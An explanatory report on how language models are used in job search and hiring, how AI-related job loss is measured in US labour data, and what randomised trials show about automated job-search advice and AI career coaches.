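# Language models in job search and career change, and the evidence on who loses work to AI

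## How job search, hiring and job loss work, and how they are measured

Large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, summarise, classify and converse. Job seekers use them to choose an occupation and write applications, and employers use them to draft adverts, sort applicants and hold interviews. The models also do some of the work that employers pay people to do, such as answering customers, writing code and preparing reports. Most of the evidence on whether they help people find work, and on who has lost work to them so far, comes from experiments and ordinary labour-market records.

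### One vacancy and one job seeker

A hotel receptionist who has lost her job and an insurance company that needs a claims handler, both imaginary, illustrate the usual stages of job search and hiring.

Before the receptionist and the insurer find each other, each has to decide what to look for. The receptionist can stay in hotels or try something else. She might ask an adviser at the public employment service, the government agency that registers unemployed people, pays or checks their benefits and helps them find work. A language model can do much of what the adviser does in that first conversation, such as turning her work history into a list of skills, naming occupations that use them, and describing the pay and training. The insurer has to turn "we are behind on claims" into a list of requirements, which a model can draft from a manager's notes. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting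 Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) review 40 works on recruitment software and warn that a preference, say for experience in insurance, can become a requirement at this early step, excluding everyone without it before a person has looked at them.

Then the two have to find each other. The receptionist reads job sites and asks people she knows, and the insurer posts an advert or searches a database of CVs. Language models now do some of this searching indirectly. One system that Zhao and Wei describe, GIRL, writes an imaginary ideal job description for a given person and then relates it to the jobs on offer. Another, ConFit v2, writes an imaginary CV for a given job. If the search misses a qualified person, she won't be considered at the later stages.

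Applying for jobs means submitting a CV, a letter and an online form for each vacancy. A language model can produce all of these in seconds. This matters if employers had relied on tailored letters as a signal, meaning something that is informative because able applicants can produce it more easily.

The employer does most of the work at the screening stage. Someone at the insurer has to read the applications, compare them with the requirements and rank them. A model can extract the facts from each CV and rank the applicants. Zhao and Wei recommend that such software mark each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown, because an applicant whose CV does not mention a work permit may still have one. If the receptionist passes screening, she receives a callback, which means any reply from the employer, such as an invitation to talk or interview. Callbacks are convenient for researchers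 because they come sooner and more often than job offers.

The receptionist can rehearse for the interview with a model that plays the interviewer. The insurer has to arrange the meeting, ask the questions, take notes and score the answers, and a model can do each of these, including holding the conversation. At the offer stage, the insurer chooses someone, settles the pay and writes a contract, and the receptionist decides whether to accept or bargain. Models can draft the messages on both sides. None of the works that Zhao and Wei coded shows that software can safely make the final hiring decision by itself. They picked those works for variety, so the set is a poor basis for estimating how many firms let software decide anyway.

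### Why vacancies and unemployed people coexist

US employers had 7.7 million job openings in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). That was more than the 6.9 million people who were unemployed in November, a figure from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

Search frictions are the obstacles that keep buyers and sellers from finding one another immediately, at no cost and with perfect information about prices. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for working out how these frictions affect markets. *Markets with search costs* (2010), a text on the prize for the general public, describes the classical view of a market as one without such frictions.

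The receptionist and the insurer face several of these obstacles. Information takes time to gather, so she cannot read every advert and the insurer cannot interview everyone who might be suitable. Jobs and applicants also differ in skill, place, hours and pay, so a nursing vacancy in Ohio is little use to an unemployed programmer in Texas. The insurer also cannot observe ability directly, and has to guess from a CV, a letter and perhaps an hour's interview how she will deal with an angry policyholder in her second year. It may reasonably leave the post open for another month in the hope of finding someone it is more sure about. For such reasons, vacancies and unemployed workers can coexist even within very narrow segments of the labour market, as a column on the economics site VoxEU points out.

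A match also needs agreement from both sides. Zhao and Wei keep two probabilities apart: that the candidate is willing to pursue the job, and that she meets its requirements. People want jobs for which they do not qualify, and employers want people who would turn them down. Better matching for one person need not mean better matching overall, either. A job site that steers too many people to one vacancy adds to the employer's pile and lowers each applicant's chance, even while clicks go up. (One job seeker's gain at the expense of another who wanted the same vacancy is known as crowding out.)

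Unemployment does not fall to zero in such a market, because existing jobs keep ending while people are still looking for new ones. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that each month a share *s* of employed people become unemployed, and a share *f* of unemployed people find a job. The unemployment rate settles where the two flows are equal, at

*s* / (*s* + *f*).

With *s* at 1 per cent and *f* at 24 per cent, that gives an unemployment rate of 1/25, or 4 per cent. If employers hire more slowly and *f* drops to 19 per cent, while *s*, the rate of job loss, stays the same, unemployment rises by a quarter, to 1/20, or 5 per cent. The average spell without work lengthens from about four months to more than five.

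### From exposure to job loss

The claims handler's job consists of five tasks: reading forms, writing to policyholders, telephoning garages, spotting fraud and deciding what to pay. **Exposure** is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or greatly speed up. If it could do so for three of the five, the job's exposure is 60 per cent, though real scores are based on much longer task lists or on records of AI use. Exposure doesn't measure whether the insurer will use the model or what it will do with the time saved, so a high score is not a forecast of job loss.

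If the insurer uses the model to draft letters and then needs fewer hours of labour for the same number of claims, that is **substitution**. If the handlers become better at settling disputed claims because they have more time for them, that is **complementarity**, because AI has made their remaining tasks more productive or more valuable. Both can happen in the same office. The number of handlers the insurer needs also depends on the volume of claims. If each handler processes 25 per cent more claims, the insurer needs a fifth fewer handlers for the old volume, but just as many as before if the volume also grows by 25 per cent.

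Forecasters disagree mostly about which of these will prevail. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose bun grows as the meat shrinks, meaning that the core task gets smaller while the checking and supervision around it expand (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). This analogy does not establish how many people will be employed to check and supervise.

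**Displacement** occurs when a worker loses a job, or an employer doesn't offer one it otherwise would have, because a technology does the work. A **separation** is any end of a job, whether by dismissal, redundancy or resignation. If a handler resigns to move to another city, that is a separation but not displacement. US official surveys define "displaced worker" more narrowly, as someone who lost a job because a plant closed, work was slack or the employer abolished the position.

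Displacement, as defined here, also includes jobs that never come up, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the insurer employs 200 claims handlers and four resign each month. That is close to the national quit rate, which Irwin (2026) puts at 2.1 per cent for October 2026 in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. For years the insurer has replaced all four, but once the model drafts the letters, it hires only two a month. A year later it has 176 handlers, 12 per cent fewer, and has laid nobody off. The people who lost out are the 24 it would have hired, perhaps including the receptionist, and they have no way of knowing it. Layoff counts and surveys of displaced workers do not include them. Only records of hiring or headcount can show the change.

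The same could happen nationally. In September 2026, US workers left or lost some 5.3 million jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Quits made up 3.4 million of these separations, and layoffs and discharges 1.6 million. Employers made 5.4 million hires. If they had made a tenth fewer, with the same number of separations, employment would have fallen by more than 400,000 that month. Firms also stop replacing people when sales are weak or borrowing is expensive, so a fall in hiring is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

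### The US labour market in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's employment statistics agency, publishes the results of two monthly surveys together. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, and the number of payroll jobs comes from a survey of employers. The household survey counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks and could take a job. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that another 5.7 million people wanted a job in August 2026 but did not meet those conditions. The unemployment rate can therefore fall because people find work or because they stop looking.

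Hiring and layoffs are both low in late 2026. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November, the newest figure, and that payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. In October employers hired at a rate of 3.4 per cent and laid off 1 per cent of their workers, and Irwin describes these rates as near historic lows. Job openings rose to their highest rate since May 2024, partly because of finance and professional services, where AI seems most likely to displace people. Most people with jobs are keeping them, but about 1.9 million people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more in November. They made up 28 per cent of the unemployed, which Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, says is the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

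The supply of workers has changed too, so the flat payroll count is not in itself evidence of AI's effect. Breakeven is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper that Lichtenberg cites put it at about 250,000 a month at its peak in 2023 and slightly below zero in late 2025, and links the drop to lower immigration. Other estimates for 2026 range from 20,000 to 50,000. In November the labour force shrank by 178,000 people, which is how unemployment could fall in a month when employers cut jobs. Goldman Sachs economists, whose outlook Lichtenberg reports in the article on layoffs, expect about another year of low hiring and low firing before AI displacement has a larger effect. National totals are consistent with that forecast but not detailed enough to test it.

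### How studies isolate an effect

People choose whether to use a job-search tool, which makes it hard to tell whether the tool helps. Users may be more energetic or more desperate than non-users, and so would have fared differently from them even without the tool.

A **randomised trial** assigns people to groups by chance. Suppose an employment service draws lots among 20,000 job seekers and offers an advice tool to half of them. Groups that large will be very nearly alike on average in schooling, energy and everything else, even things nobody thought to measure. If 44 per cent of those offered the tool have work after six months, compared with 41 per cent of the others, the gap is three percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of much more than one point, so the offer very probably helped people find work.

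Many people who are offered the tool will not use it. The **intention-to-treat effect** is the average effect of offering the tool, counting those who never used it, and here it is three points. Leaving out the non-users would bring back the original problem, because the remaining people would be those who chose to use the tool. If half the group used the tool, and the offer did nothing for the other half, the effect on users was six points. An agency deciding whether to offer the tool to everybody should use the three-point estimate.

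A change in percentage points is different from a change in per cent. The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), which is a fall of 0.1 percentage points, or about 2.4 per cent of the earlier rate. Relative figures can make a small effect look large. Zhao and Wei list a candidate-search system that raised the rate at which clicks led to further action by 17.29 per cent in a live comparison. That would be a gain of 1.7 percentage points from a base of 10 per cent, but less than 0.2 from a base of 1 per cent. A higher rate also does not establish that anyone made a better hire.

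Researchers cannot randomly assign which occupations AI affects, so they often use **difference-in-differences**, which compares how outcomes changed over time in an affected group and an unaffected one. Suppose employment of claims handlers falls by 6 per cent after language models arrive, while employment of nurses, whose work the models affect much less, falls by 2 per cent. The estimated effect is the difference, a fall of four percentage points. This assumes that employment in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. A rise in interest rates that hurt insurers more than hospitals could produce the same difference without AI. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, and they can compare occupations within the same firm, so that the firm's problems affect both groups. Neither check rules out another shock that affected only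 the exposed occupation at about the time the models arrived.

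## Trials of automated advice to job seekers

Public employment services were giving people automated advice years before ChatGPT appeared. Their software suggests occupations, counts vacancies or ranks adverts, and researchers have tested several versions in randomised trials that use official records to see who later found work. Most of these tools rely on tables of the occupations that earlier job seekers moved into, and some on statistical predictions of what people will apply for or whom employers will hire. None is a language model, but a chatbot that names suitable occupations, as the coaches in the next section do, gives much the same kind of advice, so the trial results are relevant to chatbots too.

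### General tips

The non-profit Bayes Impact launched the French website Bob Emploi in 2016. The site assessed users' chances of finding work, suggested sectors and places to look, and sent reminders and encouragement, but it did not list vacancies. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022), in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, tested it with 212,277 job seekers from 254 local offices of the French employment service. Because anyone could use the site, they randomised who was invited to use it. Between April and July 2017, the employment service invited 56 per cent of the sample to an information session and sent them three emails about the site. About 27 per cent of those invited opened an account or came to a session, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others.

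Over the next 18 months, the invitation had no detectable effect on whether people found work or how long they stayed unemployed. The trial was large enough to make this a fairly precise estimate of zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, excludes a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share who found any work and a fall of more than two days in time unemployed. These limits seem to apply to everyone invited, since even 212,000 people are too few to measure the effect on actual users so precisely. Dividing 0.4 by the 27 per cent who responded suggests that the gain among users could be as large as about 1.5 points, though the results give no evidence of any gain.

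Those invited were 2.4 percentage points more likely to meet their caseworker in the following six months. In a survey that 22 per cent of the sample answered, slightly more of them said they used their contacts and followed up on applications. They did not search for longer or apply for different kinds of job, and they were a little less likely to call themselves motivated. The diagnosis did not lower the share of people who took longer to find a job than they had expected, which was 69 per cent in the control group.

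In earlier trials, narrower tools had led to more interviews or job offers, at least for some groups. Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that researchers helped design those tools and may have made them better, whereas Bob Emploi resembles what job seekers ordinarily find online.

### Occupations with more vacancies

General tips don't tell job seekers where the jobs are, and many people don't know. In spring 2021 there were about 0.04 vacancies per job seeker in 21 Dutch occupations with poor prospects, including taxi driver, graphic designer and animal caretaker. A set of occupations that people often move to from those had more than 0.5. When asked about the alternatives they were considering, job seekers expected about one application in ten to bring an acceptable offer, whatever the real prospects were.

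Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, worked with the Dutch employment service to email people this information. Their trial covered 30,129 people, and a lottery gave two-thirds of them the email. It stated that the person's occupation had few vacancies and listed seven to nine alternatives, each with a coloured bar for the chance of finding a job and two of the main skills required. The researchers took the alternatives from the CVs of earlier job seekers, so each was a move that people had really made. Nearly 80 per cent of recipients opened at least one of the two emails. (Some also got a link to a video of people who had changed career. Only 0.5 per cent clicked on it the first time.)

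Eighteen months later, the share of recipients in work was 2.9 percentage points higher than the control group's 55.9 per cent. Recipients also worked 4.0 more hours a month (standard error 1.3) and earned €72 more (standard error €24), both gains of about 6 per cent. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. These two estimates are about three times their standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Among people who found jobs and answered a survey, 15 per cent of recipients went back to the occupation they had first searched in, compared with 21 per cent of the control group.

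These gains are for 10,738 people, about a third of those in the trial. The researchers left out everyone who already had some paid work, because the two groups had worked different hours before the first email went out, a difference that random assignment can produce by chance. They also set aside seven occupations, including receptionist, that were short of vacancies only because of the pandemic. In those occupations, the gain was 1.0 hour a month with a standard error of 1.3, so there may have been no gain. They had registered this split in advance, but as a comparison of subgroups. Averaging the results for people without work across both sets of occupations gives a gain of about 2.5 hours a month, which is smaller but still hard to attribute to chance.

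People who had been unemployed for at least 24 weeks gained sooner and more than the rest. This fits a British trial with people who had been out of work much longer, reported in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026). The trial added suggestions to the job-search site of a company that the government pays to place long-term unemployed people. Participants had been out of work for more than five years on average, and more than half had some form of disability, according to the 2022 working paper of the same title. When someone searched by occupation, the site suggested up to ten others that either needed similar skills or were common moves from the first one. It also listed 18 in-demand occupations that needed few skills.

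Among the 800 people who used the site, the suggestions raised both the share who found a job lasting at least six months and the share whose earnings passed a set threshold. The gains were 3 to 5 percentage points, a relative increase of 20 to 40 per cent. Both are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so useless advice would produce a gap this large by chance up to one time in ten. About 600 other eligible people never searched on the site. Excluding them is fair because they never learned which group they were in, but including them makes the estimates slightly smaller and no longer significant. This is encouraging evidence from a small trial, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

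Both trials based their advice on where other people went, which may be poor guidance for someone whose last job never suited them. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, tested more than 1,250 job seekers in Zurich on twelve skills and traits, such as memorisation, time management and tolerance of stress. Their site ranked occupations for one group by how closely the requirements matched each person's scores, and for another by similarity to the person's last job. A control group could only search. Over eight months both kinds of advice seemed to help a little, but neither effect was significant. With just over 400 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of five points, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the Dutch one. Skill-based advice did significantly help people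 who had little experience in a job that had matched their skills badly. This result makes sense because they had less to lose by leaving the occupation, but it comes from one subgroup of a small sample.

### Pessimists and optimists

Some people are already looking in the right place but search too little or aim too low. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, tried to identify such people in a trial with 52,465 French job seekers. They asked participants how likely they were to find a job within three months, and used a machine-learning model, trained on earlier surveys, to predict how wrong each answer was. In the control group, those they call optimists put their chances at 59 per cent on average, and 31 per cent found work. The pessimists were nearly right, putting their chances at 16 per cent when 19 per cent found work. They differed more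 in how they searched. They searched for about two hours a week less and expected less from each extra hour.

The researchers wrote a message encouraging the pessimists to search harder and apply for better-paid jobs, without trying to change their choice of occupation. It told them how many hours similar people aimed to search and what wages they aimed for. Recipients searched for 0.9 more hours a week and raised the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9 per cent. Among those who had been searching little, the share who found work rose by 2.9 percentage points. Among those who had been aiming for low wages, the chance of taking a job that paid more than their previous minimum rose by 5.3 points.

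Other participants got ordinary suggestions of related occupations. The optimists sent 11 per cent more applications to posted vacancies and 21 per cent more to the suggested occupations, but they were no more likely to find work. The pessimists mostly ignored the suggestions but found jobs more often, apparently because they sent more applications on their own initiative. More of those jobs were fixed-term. Neither message changed people's beliefs much, so the advice may have worked partly by prompting them to act.

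Encouragement does not always help. ROA's *Motivating Job Seekers*, a summary from a Dutch research centre, describes a Swedish experiment with more than 200,000 job seekers, in which 72 per cent of recipients opened the emails. Supportive messages reduced applications and slightly lowered employment, while controlling ones made people report their job search more reliably but did not help them find jobs. The French message gave people specific figures to aim for, which may be why it did better, though the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

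### Ranking individual vacancies

A job site can also recommend particular vacancies, and then it needs a rule for which to put first. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that the rule should combine how much a person would value the job with the chance of getting it. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is

*p* σ ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ)).

*p* is the chance that an application succeeds. Δ is how much more attractive the job is than the least attractive one worth applying for at that chance of success, and σ measures how much individual tastes vary. The probability that the person applies is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so *p* affects it only through Δ, not as a multiplier.

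Suppose σ is 1 and the receptionist sees a museum job with Δ of 2 and a 5 per cent chance of success, and a claims job with Δ of 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance. The probability that she applies is 88 per cent for the museum job and 62 per cent for the claims job, so software trained to predict applications would rank the museum job first. But the formula gives the museum job a value of 0.11 and the claims job 0.19, so she would benefit more from seeing the claims job.

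Bied and colleagues compared ranking rules in two experiments with the French employment service. In the first, people responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. In the second, a rule that predicted applications and a rule close to the formula both got clearly more clicks and applications than the older rules. The rule close to the formula was only modestly better for job seekers by the model's own measure, so the mistake in the museum example may do little harm in practice. The researchers did not design either experiment to measure how recommendations affect employment at scale.

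Two other trials did measure employment. Belot and colleagues' Dutch paper summarises a Swedish trial by Le Barbanchon and colleagues, which added machine-learning recommendations to the public job site. After six months, employment among recipients was 0.6 per cent higher. In a French trial by Behaghel and colleagues, software that predicted which firms would soon recruit also had small positive effects. Systems that learn from past searches tend to suggest more of what the person was already looking for, which may be one reason the gains were smaller than those from the Dutch emails.

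### Help from people

Rhode Island's reemployment programme is a benchmark for human help. Each week from February 2022 to September 2023, the state randomly selected about 150 (later 135) people newly eligible for unemployment benefits and required them to meet a job coach, usually online. The coach checked that they qualified for benefits, reviewed their skills and CV, and sometimes held a practice interview. Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*, followed 23,549 people. Selection for the programme raised the share who returned to work by 1.5 percentage points, raised annualised wages by $1,153, and shortened the time on benefits by nearly two weeks. The programme saved the state an estimated $2.64 per dollar spent.

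The coaching may not account for the whole effect. The state could suspend the benefits of people who neither attended the meeting nor reported a date for starting work, and about 31 per cent of those selected did not attend. For some, the letter alone was probably enough to speed up their search. People in the control group could have asked for the same help, but only five did, so a voluntary version would have reached almost nobody. The wage records also omit self-employment and jobs in other states, which matters in a state as small as Rhode Island.

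The effect on employment is larger than an invitation to the Bob Emploi site could plausibly have had, given that trial's results, and smaller than the estimate for the Dutch emails. But the Dutch estimate comes from people in occupations with unusually poor prospects, who had more to gain from changing direction. Human and automated help differ more clearly in cost. The British working paper by Belot and colleagues cites a counselling programme in Geneva that raised employment among long-term unemployed people by about 5 percentage points in the first year but not in the second. The programme cost about 1,000 Swiss francs per person per month for six months, and half that for the rest of the year. Each additional user of the British site cost almost nothing.

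### Crowding out

Automated advice is cheap enough that employment services may want to give it to everyone, but the gain measured in a trial may come at the expense of other job seekers. In a hypothetical region with 1,000 job seekers, the employment service gives an advice tool to 500 of them, chosen at random. Six months later, 275 of the people with the tool (55 per cent) and 225 of those without it (45 per cent) have found work. Comparing the two groups suggests that the tool adds ten percentage points. But in a similar region where nobody has the tool, 500 out of 1,000 job seekers find work, the same total as in the first region. The tool has shifted 25 jobs from one group to the other without increasing the number of people who find work.

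Researchers cannot detect crowding out with a lottery among individuals alone, because the control group is part of the same labour market. Rhode Island's trial, like the example, put about half of the claimants in each group, so some of its gain could have come at the control group's expense. To measure crowding out, researchers also have to vary how many people get help in different places.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that included all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark on 17 March 2019. Nobody got advice in ten municipalities, 60 per cent of claimants got it in 44 others, and 90 per cent got it in the remaining 44. The advice appeared on a page that claimants had to visit at least once a week. One group saw how many vacancies there were within 50 kilometres in the occupations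 they had listed. Another saw up to three alternative occupations, based on earlier job seekers' moves between occupations, and a third group saw both.

In a simple comparison across the country, people who saw vacancy counts worked about 2 per cent more hours over the year, and the other two groups had no significant gain. The researchers then took account of how many other job seekers nearby had advice. Where fewer than half did, vacancy counts and occupational suggestions each raised hours by about 9.5 per cent and earnings by about 8.5 per cent. For suggestions, that was 76 extra hours over the year, with a standard error of 18. Where more than three-quarters of job seekers had advice, the gain disappeared.

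The researchers' estimates also imply what would happen if everyone had advice. When nobody else nearby has it, occupational suggestions add 18,412 kroner to a person's earnings over the year (standard error 4,290). As the share with advice goes from zero to 100 per cent, the earnings of people without advice rise by 7,915 kroner, and the advantage of having it shrinks by 26,198 kroner. With full coverage, the gain compared with a region without any advice is

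18,412 + 7,915 − 26,198 = 129 kroner,

or about 0.1 per cent of average earnings. This extrapolates slightly, since the highest share in the trial was 91 per cent.

In the invented region, the gains of people with the tool came from losses among people without it. In Denmark, people without the tool lost nothing and may even have benefited. Instead, people with advice reduced one another's chances, because the software gave similar people similar suggestions. The data on job applications fit this explanation. Where few others had advice, people who got suggestions applied in occupations with roughly half as many applications per vacancy as those the control group applied in, although that estimate is imprecise. They had no such advantage where most people had advice.

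The size of the Danish gain is less certain than the pattern. The Dutch paper, citing a 2022 version of the study, puts the gain in areas with low coverage at only 4 to 4.5 per cent. IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, an undated summary by the Danish researchers, gives it only as "more than 5%". One weakness of the estimate for low coverage is that it depends on a small part of the country, because someone with advice could hardly live in an area with coverage below half unless it bordered one of the ten municipalities without any advice.

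Crowding out should be milder if advice moves people from occupations with few vacancies to ones with many. The Danish suggestions excluded occupations without vacancies but did not specifically steer people towards those with the best prospects. Belot and colleagues did that in the Netherlands, and used a model of the labour market to estimate the side effects. In the model, other people find one fewer job for every three additional jobs that people in the trial find, and about two-thirds of the gain would remain if everyone in the same occupations as the participants got the emails. This estimate is plausible, but it comes from a model, whereas the Danish trial measured the side effects. The Swedish trial of vacancy recommendations, which compared treated and untreated labour markets, found small side effects that were not significant, but there was little scope for side effects because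 the recommendations themselves had little effect.

### Spreading people out

Switzerland has tested an algorithm that recommends where to place refugees. The authorities assign each accepted refugee or family to a canton, and some cantons suit a given person better than others. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,000 cases from January 2020 to June 2023. For half of them, an algorithm predicted employment in each canton and recommended placements to maximise total employment. The others got a random recommendation, which approximated the existing procedure. Officials made the final decision, and neither they nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received.

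Over three years, adults in the algorithm's group spent 2.2 percentage points more of their time employed, on a base of 22.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.05 to 4.33, only just excludes zero. At the end of that period, the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 points higher (1.1 to 9.2), on a base of 47.7 per cent. The gain was also larger for people who arrived after the worst of the pandemic. The researchers had not planned either of these last two analyses in advance. The algorithm had no data on anyone's education, occupation or language skills.

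In each canton, the groups had equal quotas of places, so the algorithm could not send more refugees to the cantons with the most jobs. It could improve results only by matching refugees to cantons better. Refugees may still have taken jobs that other residents wanted, but the trial did not measure this.

Automated advice has worked best when it names specific, reachable occupations with more vacancies, and when it goes to people whose own occupation has few vacancies or who have been out of work for a long time. People who search too little may benefit more from a push to search harder than from a list of alternatives. Wide use is likely to shrink these gains wherever many similar people get the same advice. If a thousand receptionists are all advised to become claims handlers, for example, they will compete with each other for the same jobs. Better predictions would not solve that problem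 unless the software also tracked how many people it had already sent to each occupation, as the Swiss algorithm must because of its quotas.

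## Language models as career coaches

Like the software in those trials, a language model can suggest occupations, and it can also help with vacancies, CVs and interview practice in the same conversation. As of early December 2026, no randomised trial of such a coach seems to have reported whether its users find work sooner or earn more. Researchers have tested the quality of the advice and run pilots and small experiments, but most of these ended before participants could have found jobs.

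### How a coach works, and where it goes wrong

Compass, a career coach made by the organisation Tabiya, is being tested in coastal Kenya. The trial's registration, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026), describes how it works. Compass asks job seekers about their past work, including informal work, and what they want from a job. It matches their past work to a standard list of skills. It then scores each opportunity by multiplying the opportunity's fit with their preferences by an estimated chance of success, based on Kenyan labour-market data. The French ranking rule in the previous section also weighed the jobs people want against the jobs they can get. Some users then have a further conversation with Compass to plan how to act on the recommendation. Other coaches also draft applications and hold practice interviews.

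A model can introduce errors at the first step. If the receptionist mentions that she sometimes helped with the hotel's accounts, it may write that she managed them. *Testing Innovative AI for Career and Skills Navigation* (Noumi, 2026) reports that users and careers advisers found that CVs and letters written by PathPilot, a Canadian AI coach, contained inaccuracies and wording that did not fully reflect the person's experience. An exaggerated duty might get the receptionist an interview, but she would then have to discuss it with the employer.

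When a model suggests occupations based on a person's skills, its suggestions may also depend on things that should not matter, such as sex or nationality. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) asked five small open models from the Llama family for occupations in three languages, varying people's pronouns and country of origin, and found both kinds of bias. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) gave a newer model, ChatGPT-5, invented profiles of Italian graduates under 35. The jobs it suggested for men and women did not differ significantly, but another comparison of its answers did show a difference by gender (p ≈ 0.002).

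The next step is to find vacancies and courses. A model's developer collected its training text months earlier, so that text doesn't show which jobs are open today. The coach has to search current listings and pass the results to the model. Even then, an employer may have filled a post without taking down the advert, or a course may be full.

Drafting is the quickest step, and some of the advisers in the PathPilot project thought it could be too quick. They worried that people would miss what they learn by putting their own skills and achievements into words. Interview practice has a clearer advantage, because advisers with many clients rarely have time to rehearse with the same person repeatedly. (The next section covers how employers respond to AI-written applications.)

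The charity Renaissance Philanthropy has released CareerNet, a set of benchmarks for career advice. It draws on thousands of questions from CareerVillage, an online community where students ask working professionals about careers, and covers healthcare jobs, computer science and retraining. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Can AI Give Reliable Career Advice?* tested three models on 300 of these questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fully complete answers to about 77 per cent of them, while Llama 4 Maverick's answers were the most coherent. Renaissance Philanthropy compares the overall result to a C grade.

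Newer models have since replaced the ones that received that grade, and the grade depends heavily on how much an answer leaves out. The second measure, which Renaissance Philanthropy labels "correctness", is whether the answer is well written and easy to follow. An answer could therefore do well on both measures and still give the wrong licensing rule for a dental hygienist. The scoring was also automated, so these results are better for comparing models than for judging how far a job seeker can trust them.

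### Satisfaction, engagement and certificates

Most pilots measure whether users liked the tool. PathPilot's first phase, from October 2024 to January 2025, aimed to reach 500 people and to assess, among other things, how long they took to find work. The reported results from its later phase come from a survey, in which 73 per cent of the job seekers who answered agreed that PathPilot was a helpful resource for exploring careers, and none disagreed. Noumi acknowledges that this is not evidence of an effect in the labour market. People who gave up on the tool early were probably less likely to answer the survey.

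SkillUp, a US non-profit that directs people to training and jobs, was less satisfied with its own chatbot. It tested the chatbot with 500 people and then 5,000, and calls the results "mixed" in *When “Good Enough” Isn’t Good Enough*. It handled simple questions well but did not do enough for people who lacked confidence or were overwhelmed by choices. In later tests, users engaged more with prompts about their own situation, such as whether a particular course would suit them, than with general prompts about a course's pros and cons.

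MDRC, a research organisation known for trials of social programmes, evaluated this chatbot. MDRC called the tool NavGPT in its plan and SkillUp AI in a later brief, but these are almost certainly one project, because the partners are the same and SkillUp links the two. MDRC's *2025 in Review* lists the brief as a 2025 publication. *How Can AI Help Job Seekers?* (2026), an MDRC guide that the US government's PeerTA listed in July 2026, draws on an evaluation of an unnamed coaching tool, probably this chatbot. The guide concludes that AI can help people in the early stages of exploring careers, but that they still need personal support from staff.

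MDRC planned a second phase as a randomised experiment, which would measure whether people used the chatbot and whether they started and finished training courses. It would not show whether the training led to a job, because MDRC left employment and earnings to a possible later study.

Per Scholas, a US non-profit that offers free technology training, has tested a chatbot called Coach. CareerVillage began developing it in 2023 and released it in 2024, according to Bellwether's *Built for Learning* (2026). Two pilots with more than 300 learners compared making Coach optional with building it into weekly classes from the start. Per Scholas reports that when Coach was built into classes, 92 per cent of learners used it and 89 per cent of those studying cybersecurity earned their certificate. It describes these outcomes as stronger than those of the optional version, but gives no figures for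 the latter. Because both groups could use Coach, the pilots cannot show whether learners would have done worse without it. Per Scholas has not reported how many found jobs.

A different tool at Per Scholas, an automated tutor for the CompTIA exams in information technology, provides firmer evidence on certificates. *ITS Learning Partnership 2026* (2026), a summary by the American Institutes for Research (AIR), reports that learners with access to the tutor were 25 per cent more likely (in relative terms, not percentage points) to earn their certificate within a month of the course ending. The tutor had no effect on how many learners completed the course or earned further certificates. A tutor that drills people in exam questions ought to raise exam results, and this one apparently did so with about two hours of use per learner who tried it. AIR expected results on employment and earnings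 in May 2026, but the summary does not include any, so it does not show whether employers hire more of these learners.

In *Same Stories, Different Journeys*, Tan, Ma and colleagues (2026) built JobMate, which turns job seekers' posts on the Chinese social network RedNote into chatbot characters. In a laboratory study of 24 university students, some used JobMate and the others browsed RedNote as usual. Those who browsed came across a wide range of careers but had to work out alone how other people's stories applied to them. The JobMate users described constraints they had not stated before and sometimes disputed the chatbot's view of their abilities. They had less reason to continue when the collection of posts did not cover the career they wanted or the replies were too general.

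Tan and colleagues rely mainly on interviews and chat logs. They do not treat the two groups as a treatment and a control, and 24 people would be too few for that comparison. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), a model played an older version of the participant. The study had 36 people in three groups and measured clarity of career goals over one week. Studies like these can improve a coach's design, but they are too small and short to detect an effect on employment.

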